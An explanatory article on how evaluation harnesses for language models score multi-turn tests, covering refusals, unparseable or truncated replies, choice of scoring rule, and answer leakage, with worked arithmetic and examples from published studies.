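# How evaluation harnesses for language models handle leaked answers, refusals, off-format replies and over-long replies

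## What an evaluation harness does between a conversation and a score

An evaluation harness is software that runs a test on a language model. It sends the test prompts, manages the conversation, extracts the model's answers and computes a score. The test itself is called the benchmark, and it consists of a set of questions with stored correct answers and a rule for marking the model's answers. The same benchmark can run in many harnesses, but people quote scores under the benchmark's name alone. For example, "63.7 on MMLU" identifies the benchmark, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, but not the harness used to run it.

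The omission matters especially for tests that run over several turns, because some of those conversations end without a clear right or wrong answer. The correct answer may leak to the model partway through, the model may decline the task, its reply may be in a format the software cannot read, or the reply may be cut off mid-sentence by a length limit. The harness has to score each of these conversations or exclude it from the count, and the benchmark's questions and answers do not specify which.

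Researchers began writing this software because they could not reproduce one another's results. EleutherAI, an open research group, built one of the best-known examples, the LM Evaluation Harness, in 2021. It did so because, according to its *Evaluating LLMs*, minor implementation details often determine how well a model performs, so results from one codebase do not simply carry over to another. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reviews three years of using the harness. The harness defines a benchmark as a "task" that bundles the data, the prompt template, the type of request and the rules for processing the model's output. In one type of request, the harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer, without having it write a reply. Every question then yields an answer, so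 refusals, unreadable replies and length limits become problems only when the model writes freely, as it must in a conversation.

### The path from test item to score

A test item has a question and a reference answer, which the benchmark stores as correct. For a multi-turn test, the designers must also decide how to reveal the question over several turns. The pipeline in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cuts a complete instruction into fragments called shards and reveals at most one per turn. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reuses that pipeline for models that answer using retrieved documents. In one of its conversations, the user first asks for the population of a city, then adds in the next turn that the figure comes from the 2010 census.

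The harness wraps the opening shard in a prompt and may add a system message with general instructions or a line specifying the answer format. It also fixes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the token cap, which limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model can generate in one reply. After the first turn, a second language model plays the user. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* this simulated user is always GPT-4o-mini. It receives the dialogue so far and the remaining shards, selects at most one shard and rewords it as a short continuation. The tested model then replies, with no explicit notice that it is in this kind of conversation.

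Before marking a reply, the harness classifies it, again with GPT-4o-mini, as an answer attempt, a clarification request, interrogation, discussion, hedging, a refusal or a missing response. Only answer attempts go on to the scorer. In one setting with document retrieval, 44.2% of the model's turns were answer attempts, 40.7% were clarification requests and 9.0% were discussion, so more than half of its turns were never marked. Classification errors carry over into the score. If the classifier labels a tentative but correct answer as hedging, the model gets no credit for it. The classifier may also mistake a passing guess for an answer attempt, in which case the model may be marked wrong for an answer it never committed to.

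The categories can also overlap. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) collected responses from 11,528 calls to eight models and classified each one before scoring it. It recorded truncation separately from the other labels because a reply can hit the token cap and still contain a readable answer.

The next step is answer extraction, in which the harness searches the reply for the span it will compare with the reference answer, often by matching a pattern such as "Answer: C". Biderman and colleagues call this comparison the "Key Problem" of the field because people can word the same answer in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two wordings agree are language models, which are also what is being tested. For most purposes, a reply of "roughly 8.2 million" agrees with a reference answer of 8,175,133, but it fails an exact match.

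Last, the harness aggregates the marks, typically into a mean. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, examined 57 open-source harnesses and found that 96.5% compute such summary statistics but only 22.8% quantify the uncertainty around them. They also classified 16,560 GitHub issues filed by users and developers. About a quarter of those concerning the scoring stage came from code that computed the wrong thing without an error message. For instance, the LM Evaluation Harness once returned near-perfect summarisation scores for a Llama model, and a user found the bug only by checking the scores against published results.

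### What several turns add

A single-turn harness runs this path once per item. A multi-turn harness runs it once per turn and includes the model's earlier replies in later prompts. If the model guesses a city in its first reply, that guess stays in the prompt for the rest of the conversation. Two runs that begin with the same shard can therefore soon become quite different tests.

A loop can also produce several answers to one question. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the exchange ends when an attempt is correct or the shards run out, so a model can answer wrongly on its second turn and still pass on its fourth. A harness that scored only the first attempt would fail the same transcript.

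The second model can also make mistakes. It can change a shard's meaning when rewording it, or give away something the tested model should have worked out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, warns in its newsletter that the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect on the score. Only a minority of harnesses can run such tests. Zhao and colleagues found that 31.6% of the harnesses they studied support interactive loops, while 94.7% support sending a batch of inputs through in one pass.

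### Two accuracies from one set of transcripts

The same model can get different scores depending on how the harness processes its replies. A measurement artifact is a difference in scores caused by the harness rather than the ability being tested. Artifacts can affect some models more than others. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) examines systems that distribute questions among models of different sizes. In that study, the parser failed on 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU replies and 5.4% of the largest model's, mostly because the replies had reached the length limit. Some of the measured gap between the small and large models therefore came from differences in how many of their replies the parser could read.

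Non-answers of this kind make the choice of denominator important. Raw accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all test items, counting every non-answer as wrong. Answered-only accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the items for which the harness obtained a scorable answer. Let N be the number of items, A the number with a scorable answer and C the number correct. The share of items without a scorable answer is u = 1 − A/N, and since C/N = (A/N) × (C/A),

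raw accuracy = (1 − u) × answered-only accuracy.

This holds by arithmetic for any test. It separates how often the harness got an answer it could score from how often those answers were right. It doesn't show whether the model or the harness is responsible for a high u, because u rises both when a model refuses and when a parser is too strict.

In an invented example, a model goes through 100 test conversations. It answers correctly in 60 and wrongly in 20. It refuses in 8, gives an unparseable reply in 5 and reaches the token cap before answering in 4. In the remaining 3, it gives the correct answer after that answer has leaked to it.

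| Rule (invented data) | Correct | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks fail, non-answers fail | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Leaks count as correct, non-answers fail | 63 | 100 | 63% |
| Only answered and leak-free conversations | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Only answered conversations, leaks count as correct | 63 | 83 | 75.9% |

If leaked answers are scorable, u is 0.17 and 63% = 0.83 × 75.9%. If they are not, u is 0.20 and 60% = 0.80 × 75%. The model is the same in every row. Dropping the non-answers raises the score by 13 to 15 points here, while scoring the three leaks changes it by at most 3 points.

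Raw accuracy is more useful to a company putting the model in front of customers, because it counts the 17 conversations in 100 that produced no usable answer as wrong. Answered-only accuracy better reflects how well the model does when it answers, but using it as an estimate for all 100 items assumes that the model would have been right equally often on the missing 17. Depending on how many of those it would have got right, the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 63% to 80%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. A second invented model that always answers, with 68 right and 32 wrong, beats the first on raw accuracy (68% to 63%) but loses to it on answered-only accuracy (68% to 75.9%).

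Real gaps between the two measures can be far larger. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested tool-using models in 41 languages, asking each to write its steps in a fixed syntax that a single pattern could extract. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tended to write plain sentences instead, such as "We will use Translate." Its raw accuracy was 1.7%, and rose to 44.2% when the prompt included two worked examples of the format. Under the identity, the gain came entirely from the scorable share, which rose from 2.1% to 58.4%, while accuracy among scorable replies fell from 81.3% to 75.7%. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the examples made the model's replies easier to parse but did not make the model more capable.

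That is mostly right, though the evidence is less clear-cut than the claim. The 81.3% is based on only 299 of about 14,000 replies, and those were hardly a random sample. The same two worked examples also helped Qwen3, even though the parser could already read its output. Its accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 61.1% to 75.6%. Worked examples can evidently do more than fix the format, but a gain of that size is far too small to explain a twenty-five-fold rise.

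In other tests, the model itself causes the non-answers. *CausalVerify* (2026) has models write programs that carry out causal analyses, in 100 scenarios each. GPT-5's programs ran in 76 scenarios and gave the correct result in 72, for scores of 72% raw and 94.7% answered-only. GPT-4o's ran in 78 and were correct in 62, for scores of 62% and 79.5%. Counting only programs that ran widens GPT-5's lead from 10 points to 15. But a user would consider a program that crashes a failure, so the raw score seems the fairer headline figure here.

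The wording of the test also changes u. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, questions that asked models directly for an exchange rate between two outcomes drew 71.9% valid answers and 8.6% refusals, while a more qualitative format drew 92.3% valid answers. The paper treats a refusal as evidence about the test, and dropping refusals as missing values would discard that evidence.

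### Why scores from different harnesses are hard to compare

Nobody seems to have an exact count of the harnesses in use. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number at more than two dozen. Zhao and colleagues studied 57, including tools for computer vision and other kinds of machine learning, but excluded any with fewer than 500 GitHub stars.

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to bring results from different evaluation harnesses into one format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group spanning many institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. Its opening example is LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which scored 63.7 on MMLU under Stanford's HELM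 harness and 48.8 under the LM Evaluation Harness. IBM Research says such discrepancies can reach 20 percentage points.

Published records often do not let anyone trace them. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records state the token cap, so a reader who sees a low score usually cannot tell whether the cap cut replies short. Every Eval Ever has optional records for single test items, with fields for how the harness extracted the answer, what score it gave, and errors such as refusals and timeouts. But when a log from the LM Evaluation Harness contains no numeric result for an item, Every Eval Ever's converter gives it a score of zero and marks it incorrect, so a non-answer can look like a wrong answer.

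Item-level records help where they exist. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results item by item with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official replies from one model, Pythia, were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced text and scored low but above zero. The researchers attribute the official zeros to a fault in serving the model, which the average score alone would not have shown.

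Epoch AI reports that four popular code libraries use four different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant on so few questions. Older models' scores varied more. Biderman and colleagues found that listing lettered options in the prompt raised Mistral-7B's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%.

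The biggest source of errors that Epoch AI found was the provider, the company that hosts the model and returns its replies. Some providers returned error messages or empty replies, and some cut replies off well below the token cap Epoch AI requested. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and scored it as wrong if it still failed. For its public results, it instead clears the errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases.

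The word "harness" can mislead here, because much of the work on AI agents uses it for the scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop within which an agent works. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses it this way, and cites Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Other papers found much smaller effects. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the average effect of a harness lay between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that swapping one agent harness for another changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, and recommends publishing such a rerun beside every claimed difference.

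That control suits any comparison in which the model produces new replies. When two scoring rules are applied to the same transcripts, as in the invented example, there is no run-to-run noise to subtract, so the whole difference in scores comes from the rules.

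## Which reply in a conversation counts as the answer

Unlike a single-turn test, a conversation may give the harness five replies to choose from, and their answers may differ. If a model gives the right answer on its fourth turn and then changes to a wrong one on its fifth, whether the conversation passes depends on which reply the harness marks.

Much of the evidence on which reply counts as the answer comes from one harness, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, whose code is public. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues released it in May 2025 with *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which reported that models do far worse when a user gives them a task piece by piece than all at once.

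### How the harness runs a conversation

A language model makes the shards by splitting an existing benchmark question and rewriting each piece as something a user might type. The first shard states the overall goal and each later shard adds one detail. Two of the researchers then check every set by hand.

One example in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* is a school maths problem split into five shards. The first shard is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four each add one fact: he is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

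In an invented example, the model responds to the opening shard by asking how many snowballs Jay needs. The harness classifies this as a clarification and doesn't mark it. The simulated user, which can choose the shard that best fits the exchange, replies that he wants 60. The model explains that the answer depends on how fast he works, which the harness classifies as discussion. The user gives the rate of 20 an hour, and the model answers 3 hours. The harness classifies this as an answer attempt, extracts the "3" and marks it wrong, because the reference answer is 5. The user mentions the sister, the model repeats its answer, and the harness marks it wrong again. Finally, the user mentions the melting. If the model now answers 5 hours, the harness gives the conversation full marks and stops. If it answers 3 hours again, the conversation scores zero because no shards are left.

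A reply's class determines what the harness marks. A clarification is one short question, while an interrogation is several. Hedging means giving different answers for different cases, such as 3 hours if nothing melts and longer if something does. A refusal is a statement that the model can't answer, with no follow-up question, so a reply that only says the model lacks information can count as a refusal. An empty reply counts as missing.

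Under best-attempt scoring, the score for the whole conversation is the highest mark that any attempt received. A model that gets five shards can make up to five attempts, and only the best one counts.

### The size of the drop

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks. Four tasks have answers that are either right or wrong: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools and solving maths problems. Answers to the other two, captioning tables and summarising documents, are scored from 0 to 100. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three settings, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. In the "full" setting, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In the "concat" setting, it gets all the shards in one message, as a list. In the "sharded" setting, it gets them over several turns.

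The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90 points to 65, which is 28% of the original score. The abstract's average drop of 39% is calculated differently. The researchers divide each model's sharded score by its full score on each task, average those ratios over the tasks, and then average over the models. GPT-4.1's six ratios are 0.75, 0.49, 0.66, 0.52, 0.77 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.62, so its average drop is 38%.

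This method gives every task equal weight, even those with low scores. Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 on the summary task is only 10 points, but it counts as a drop of 86%. The method is not the main reason for the mismatch, though, because averaging all the scores in the results table directly still gives a drop of 40%, from about 66 to 39. The 90 and 65 therefore cannot be averages over all the models and tasks. They are closer to the stronger models' scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks, where GPT-4.1 went from 94 to 63.

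Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions were sharded instead of given in full, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled. But these measures are very coarse on right-or-wrong tasks. A model that passes an instruction in six of ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, so a fall from ten passes to six shows up entirely as lost reliability.

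### Replications with newer models

Newer models have since replaced all 15 in the original study, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but several papers from 2026 find a drop in newer models too. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the six tasks with five models and marked only the final reply. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest in the full setting, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop.

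GPT-4o appears in both studies. Its average over the six tasks fell by about 28 points in the original and by 19 in the rerun. Marking only the final reply should, if anything, make the sharded setting harder, so the scoring rule does not explain the smaller drop. Li and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 instead of 1, normalised the scores, and treated incomplete requests as missing data instead of failures, which left 2,989 of 3,135 model-instruction pairs.

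In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the simulated user's goal also changes during the conversation. Models including GPT 5.1, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost up to roughly 30% of their single-turn accuracy in most of the tests. The losses were larger on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software, but several agents there reached their limit of 100 tool calls and timed out. Part of that drop therefore comes from unfinished runs, and a higher limit might have reduced it.

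Training can close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the sharded accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by training it to hold back its answer in the early turns. Waiting is always a good strategy in this harness because the user eventually supplies every missing detail. Real users may give up first, so some of the gain could be specific to the test.

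### Whether the harness causes the drop

Laban and colleagues argue that the drop reflects the models' behaviour and is not an artifact of their setup. The setup could cause a drop in several ways, and the evidence against some of them is much stronger than against others.

The rewritten shards might have lost information from the original instruction. The concat setting tests this by using the same shards without the conversation. Models kept 95.1% of their full score, so rewording accounts for only about 5 of the 39 percentage points. The share kept ranged from 86.5% for the small OLMo-2-13B to 103.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

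This control is not fully independent, because the researchers used a similar test to choose the instructions. They ran each candidate ten times each in the full setting, in the concat setting and with the later shards shuffled, and kept it only if both sharded versions scored at least 80% as high as the original. A high concat score in the main experiment is therefore partly a result of the selection. But if the selection affects the reported drop, it probably makes it smaller, because the filter removes instructions whose shards had lost something important, and models would have done badly on those in the sharded setting too.

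The researchers also dropped instructions that split into fewer than three pieces, and only 45 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, remained after selection. The 39% average therefore applies only to instructions with enough separate requirements to spread over a conversation.

Errors by the simulated user, the classifier or the extractor could also lower the sharded scores. To check for such errors, the researchers read a sample of conversations from the four right-or-wrong tasks (200 according to the text, 100 according to the caption of the results). The simulated user revealed exactly one full shard in 96.0% of its turns, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time, and extraction succeeded 97.0% of the time. Later turns often made up for an error, so 97.8% of the conversations were valid. If 2 conversations in 100 were invalid, the true rate could be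 as high as about 7%, still far too low to explain the drop. The researchers reported results by task rather than by tested model, so the audit is less useful for judging whether errors affected the ranking.

An audit like this finds cases where the harness broke its own rules, but the rules themselves need a separate check, starting with the number of attempts. A model gets one attempt in the full setting but may get several in the sharded setting, with credit for the best. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the sharded setting, since a model can get credit for a lucky guess or for an answer it memorised in training. Scores drop in the sharded setting despite this advantage, which makes the finding more convincing.

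The advantage may be small in practice, because each wrong attempt stays in the conversation. On the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9 points, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The paper takes this as evidence that early attempts do harm. However, the stopping rule could produce some of the same pattern, because a correct first attempt ends the conversation. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth, and the earlier groups would contain only conversations in which the first attempt was wrong. It is unclear from the paper whether they measured it this way.

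Better evidence that earlier replies matter comes from an experiment in which the user restated every shard in one last message and told the model that its previous solutions were wrong. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored in the full setting, even though it now had all the information and an extra attempt. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also reproduces the drop on maths problems and finds that scores partly recover when the harness leaves out the model's earlier replies, a method that belongs with masking.

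A conversation in which the model never attempts an answer earns no points, because the harness has nothing to mark, even if the model asked sensible questions throughout. This could lower sharded scores for reasons unrelated to correctness, but it can't explain most of the drop. On the database and tool-calling tasks, models usually attempted an answer from the first turn, yet their average scores fell from 88 to 36 on the database task and from 90 to 51 on the tool-calling task. On the captioning and summary tasks, the harness treats every reply as an attempt, and scores still fell by about a third. Conversations without an attempt could explain more of the drop on the code and maths tasks, where models varied in when they first answered.

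The paper describes the classifier only as part of the sharded conversation, so it is unclear whether single-turn replies must also be classified as answer attempts before the harness extracts an answer. The paper reports the length of extracted answers in all three settings, which suggests that the extractor runs on single-turn replies too. If those replies skip the classifier, classification errors can lower only the sharded scores, probably by a few points at most given the audit results. The published code should show whether they skip it.

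Scores in the harness also didn't drop on a seventh task, translating a German document into English two sentences at a time. GPT-4o scored 35.9 in the full setting and 40.9 in the sharded one. New sentences don't change the correct translation of earlier ones, so the model never has to revise its work. This suggests that splitting a task over several turns doesn't automatically lower scores.

These checks make it very unlikely that the harness alone caused the drop. The drop's implications for the models are more debatable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that offering a tentative answer early is a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful. The argument seems reasonable for the first reply, and best-attempt scoring doesn't directly penalise an early answer. It is weaker for a model that still answers "3 hours" after being told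 about the melting.

### The same harness with document retrieval

The largest replication, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, covers 1.5 million conversations with ten models. Each of its 750 questions requires several facts, and in most settings a search system retrieved documents for the model at each turn.

When the researchers prepared these questions, the model that wrote the shards sometimes included an intermediate answer or turned a clue into a direct sub-question. In one example, the user is supposed to say that a show's creator is whoever voices Glenn Quagmire. A shard that named the actor would do one step of the reasoning for the tested model. Such a leak makes the sharded version easier than the original and could hide part of a real drop in performance. The researchers tightened the instructions for writing shards and reviewed all 750 sets by hand.

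They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. As in the original harness, a conversation received the score of its best attempt, or zero if it had none. Without retrieval, the average score fell 17%, from 23.0 to 19.0. With retrieval, it fell 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far and 16.3% when it used only the latest message.

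Several differences could explain why these drops are much smaller than 39%, including the type of question, the choice of models and partial credit. When the harness keeps the highest score from several attempts, a half-right answer on turn two still counts even if every later answer is worse, whereas a model in the single-turn setting gets only one attempt.

### Best attempt, any turn or final turn

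Best-attempt scoring is one of three common rules. The other two are final-turn scoring, which marks only the last reply, and any-turn scoring, which is for tests with several marking criteria. Any-turn scoring counts a criterion as met if any reply met it, even if no single reply met all the criteria.

Suppose a test has criteria with weights wᵢ that add up to W, and let mᵢₜ be 1 if reply t meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. With T replies, the scores are:

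final turn = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢT / W

best attempt = maxₜ (Σᵢ wᵢmᵢₜ) / W

any turn = Σᵢ wᵢ(maxₜ mᵢₜ) / W

The final-turn score never exceeds the best-attempt score, which never exceeds the any-turn score. In an invented example, the two equally weighted criteria are naming a crisis line and asking whether a user in distress is safe. The first of three replies names a crisis line, the second asks about safety, and the third does neither.

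| Rule | What the harness marks | Score (invented data) |
|---|---|---|
| Final turn | The third reply | 0% |
| Best attempt | The first or second reply | 50% |
| Any turn | Each criterion wherever a reply met it | 100% |

For a question with one right answer, such as the snowball problem, best-attempt and any-turn scoring give the same result. Final-turn scoring can differ if the model gives a correct answer and later changes it. This can't happen in transcripts from the original harness, because it ends the conversation at the first correct answer. Testing whether the model would keep its answer requires new runs in which the conversation continues.

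The stopping rule also depends on knowing the reference answer. A user who asks for help with a sum usually can't tell which of three answers is correct and will probably act on the last one, so final-turn scoring is the better guide for that user. Best-attempt scoring makes more sense for code, since a programmer can run each version and keep the one that works.

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing which reply counts as the answer. Their benchmark has 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, of which 419 have several turns, nearly always three. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and revised a list of weighted criteria for each conversation. The tested model writes every reply, and a panel of three language models judges whether the last reply meets each criterion.

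Crediting any turn instead of the last one marked an additional 13.5% of criteria as met. It also reduced agreement with clinicians on a sample of conversations from 91.2% of judgments to 83.2%. Raw agreement of this kind can be misleading, because two judges who both say "met" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

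A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.810 under final-turn scoring, which implies an expected chance agreement of about 54%. It fell to 0.612 under any-turn scoring, and agreement was lower on all seven types of criteria.

As the paper acknowledges, the comparison shows only that the panel applied the chosen rule faithfully, not that final-turn scoring is the better rule. Rein and colleagues had told the clinicians to grade the final turn, so a panel that did the same was always likely to agree with them more. In a fair test, clinicians would judge the whole conversation without being told which replies to count.

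The paper justifies the rule by arguing that users experience the reply they receive, and that something said only in an abandoned earlier turn doesn't help them. That argument works when a model gets a sum wrong and later corrects it. It is less persuasive for a crisis line, because the number is still on the user's screen two messages later. The researchers examined 200 replies that had recognised a crisis but failed a criterion about directing the user to help. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, the model had offered a route to human help earlier and left it out of the final reply. The scoring rule fails these replies without evidence on the clinical question of whether the model should have repeated the offer.

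Any-turn scoring also raised the 25 models' scores by different amounts, so the choice of rule can affect their ranking as well as their scores.

Models averaged 68.5% on the multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on the single-turn ones. Unlike the sharded experiments, this comparison uses different conversations in the two groups, so the multi-turn ones may be harder or have more demanding criteria. The final-turn rule may lower their scores further. The researchers also asked clinicians to label each turn for safety, to find where in a conversation models went wrong. They withdrew that analysis because agreement among the clinicians was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03.

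## How answers leak into a test conversation

A harness can grade the right reply by a sensible rule and still give credit for an answer the model didn't work out. Answer leakage happens when information that appears during a test gives away the reference answer to whoever is supposed to work it out. In the snowball problem, a simulated user can say that Jay wants 60 snowballs, since that is part of the question. But if the simulated user says that Jay will be ready in 5 hours, it has leaked the answer, and the model can get full marks by repeating it.

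Leakage puts the answer into the test conversation itself, where a harness can search for it. Contamination of training data happens before the test and leaves no clear trace in the transcript, so researchers usually have to infer it. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) defines contamination as evaluating a model on examples that its training data included, explicitly or implicitly. The researchers compared GPT models' results on programming and maths problems released before and after the models' training cutoffs. Pass rates varied with a problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, which they took as strong evidence of contamination. Researchers can remove a leak and run the same model again, but they can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

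### Full, partial and step-by-step disclosure

In full disclosure, the user states the answer. In partial disclosure, the user narrows the possibilities or does some of the work. In step-by-step disclosure, the user spreads the work over several messages, none of which gives away much alone. In an invented version of the snowball conversation, the user says that 8 snowballs melt each hour, then that Jay gains 12 an hour, then that he has to divide 60 by 12. No message contains the reference answer, but the model only has to do one division. A program that searched each message for "5" would miss this leak and wrongly flag the "15 minutes" in the original question.

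A hint that leaves the model only one calculation to do may or may not count as a leak, depending on what the item is meant to test. In a school maths problem, the hard part is mostly choosing the right operations, so a hint that names the last one gives away nearly everything. If the item tests exact arithmetic, the model still has to do the step being tested.

A real example comes from *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026), a study of how AI agents recover when software rejects their requests. The agents had to convert recipes under strict rules. Going from 4 servings to 6.5 means multiplying every amount by 1.625, so 2 cups become 3.25. The study's leak check flags the number 1.625 as giving away the answer, even though the model would still have to multiply. However, it allows an error message stating that the ratio 4 → 7 requires exact precision, from which a model can get the factor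 with one division. On the 1.625 task, models succeeded in 8 of 9 attempts when given only a message of this kind, and in 6 of 9 when also given the exact amounts. Canedo concludes that capable models can recompute the amounts from the message. Even so, the message may not be a leak, because it only repeats two numbers the model already had.

The definition of a leak also depends on who is supposed to do the work. In some tests the model has to notice that it lacks a fact and ask the user for it, so a user who answers the question is doing what the test intends. In tests of AI tutors, a leak occurs when the tested model gives a student the solution the student should have found.

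### Task text and error messages

The recipe study compared three kinds of error message. A generic message said only that validation had failed. A diagnosis explained the problem in plain English, such as that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine. A structured suggestion added the exact replacement in machine-readable form. The agent could retry up to five times. Models that received a diagnosis were supposed to work out the fix themselves. The structured suggestion deliberately supplied the fix, because the study was measuring how much that helped.

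In an earlier version of the experiment, diagnoses did roughly as well as suggestions, which would have reversed the study's main conclusion. The researchers traced this to two leaks. First, the diagnoses contained the fixes, including brand names, replacement ingredients and calculated amounts, so both groups were getting the answer. Removing the fixes did not widen the gap as the researchers expected. They then found that the test software was also copying each task's description and success criteria into the prompt. These notes were meant for the experimenters and included the line "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream".

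The notes reached the model under all three conditions, but they still distorted the comparison. A model that already has the answer gains little from a suggestion that contains it, so the leak mostly raised scores for generic messages and diagnoses.

With both leaks removed, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 10% of attempts with generic messages, 60% with diagnoses and 96.7% with suggestions. Suggestions beat diagnoses by 36.7 percentage points for that model, 40.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Each model made 30 attempts under each condition, so GPT-4o-mini's gap could easily be due to chance.

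Canedo describes the earlier result only as a rough tie, so it's unclear how many points the leaks were worth. The researchers looked for leaks because the result had gone against their expectations, and looked again when the first repair did not produce the expected gap. The leaks were real, but researchers who search this way may never look for a leak that favours their hypothesis.

A routine scan avoids that problem because it runs before anyone has seen the results. The study's scan first collects known fixes from the tables the software uses to check requests, such as its lists of incompatible ingredients and certified flour brands. It adds phrases, such as "1.625" or "11 eggs", that the researchers chose by hand because a capable model would recognise the answer in them. It then searches every task field the model can see and reports a failure if it finds a match. Other benchmarks could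 adapt the scan by substituting their own answers and fields.

The scan can catch only the strings on its list. In a task about meringue, the diagnosis named the problem so clearly that it served as a complete instruction, and adding the structured suggestion did not improve the results. The wording of the diagnoses therefore affects the size of the gap even when no message contains a listed fix. Canedo acknowledges that a bare error code would have widened the gap, while asking for "a traditional French dairy substitute" would have narrowed it. A scan of fixed text also can't check what a simulated user will say during the conversation.

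The researchers repeated the experiment with a made-up billing service and ran the same scan. All 90 attempts with suggestions succeeded, compared with 47.8% of attempts with diagnoses. They consider this weaker evidence than the recipe result because they wrote both the service's rules and the suggestions, which came very close to an answer key.

### Feedback that rules out answers

A harness can leak an answer without stating it. If it tells the model that an option is wrong and allows another try, the model has fewer options to guess from.

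Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. On its first try it gets the 40% it knows plus a quarter of the other 60%, for a score of 55%. If it hears that a guess was wrong and picks a different option, it has tried half the options after two tries and three-quarters after three. In general, with m options, k tries and a share p of known answers,

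score = p + (1 − p) × k/m

| Tries allowed (invented data) | Model that knows 40% | Model that knows 60% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 3 | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The extra tries raise both models' scores and shrink the gap between them, although neither model has more knowledge on its third try than on its first. This makes a real difference in knowledge harder to detect. With a few hundred questions, a 5-point gap could easily be noise.

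The formula assumes that the model never repeats a rejected option. A model that forgot its earlier guesses and picked at random each time would score about 66% after two tries and 75% after three. Most of the gain from a second try therefore comes from having another guess. Remembering the rejected options adds about 4 points after two tries and about 10 points after three.

Open-ended questions are much harder to solve by elimination, because ruling out one answer leaves countless others. Even so, agents in the recipe study succeeded in 10% to 20% of attempts after receiving only generic failure messages. Canedo attributes these successes to trial and error and to recipes that reminded the model of a familiar fix, such as a well-known gluten-free brand.

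A harness can give unintended feedback. *Lost in Conversation* ends a conversation at the first correct answer. The harness doesn't tell the model this rule, but a model that knew it could infer from another user message that its last answer was wrong.

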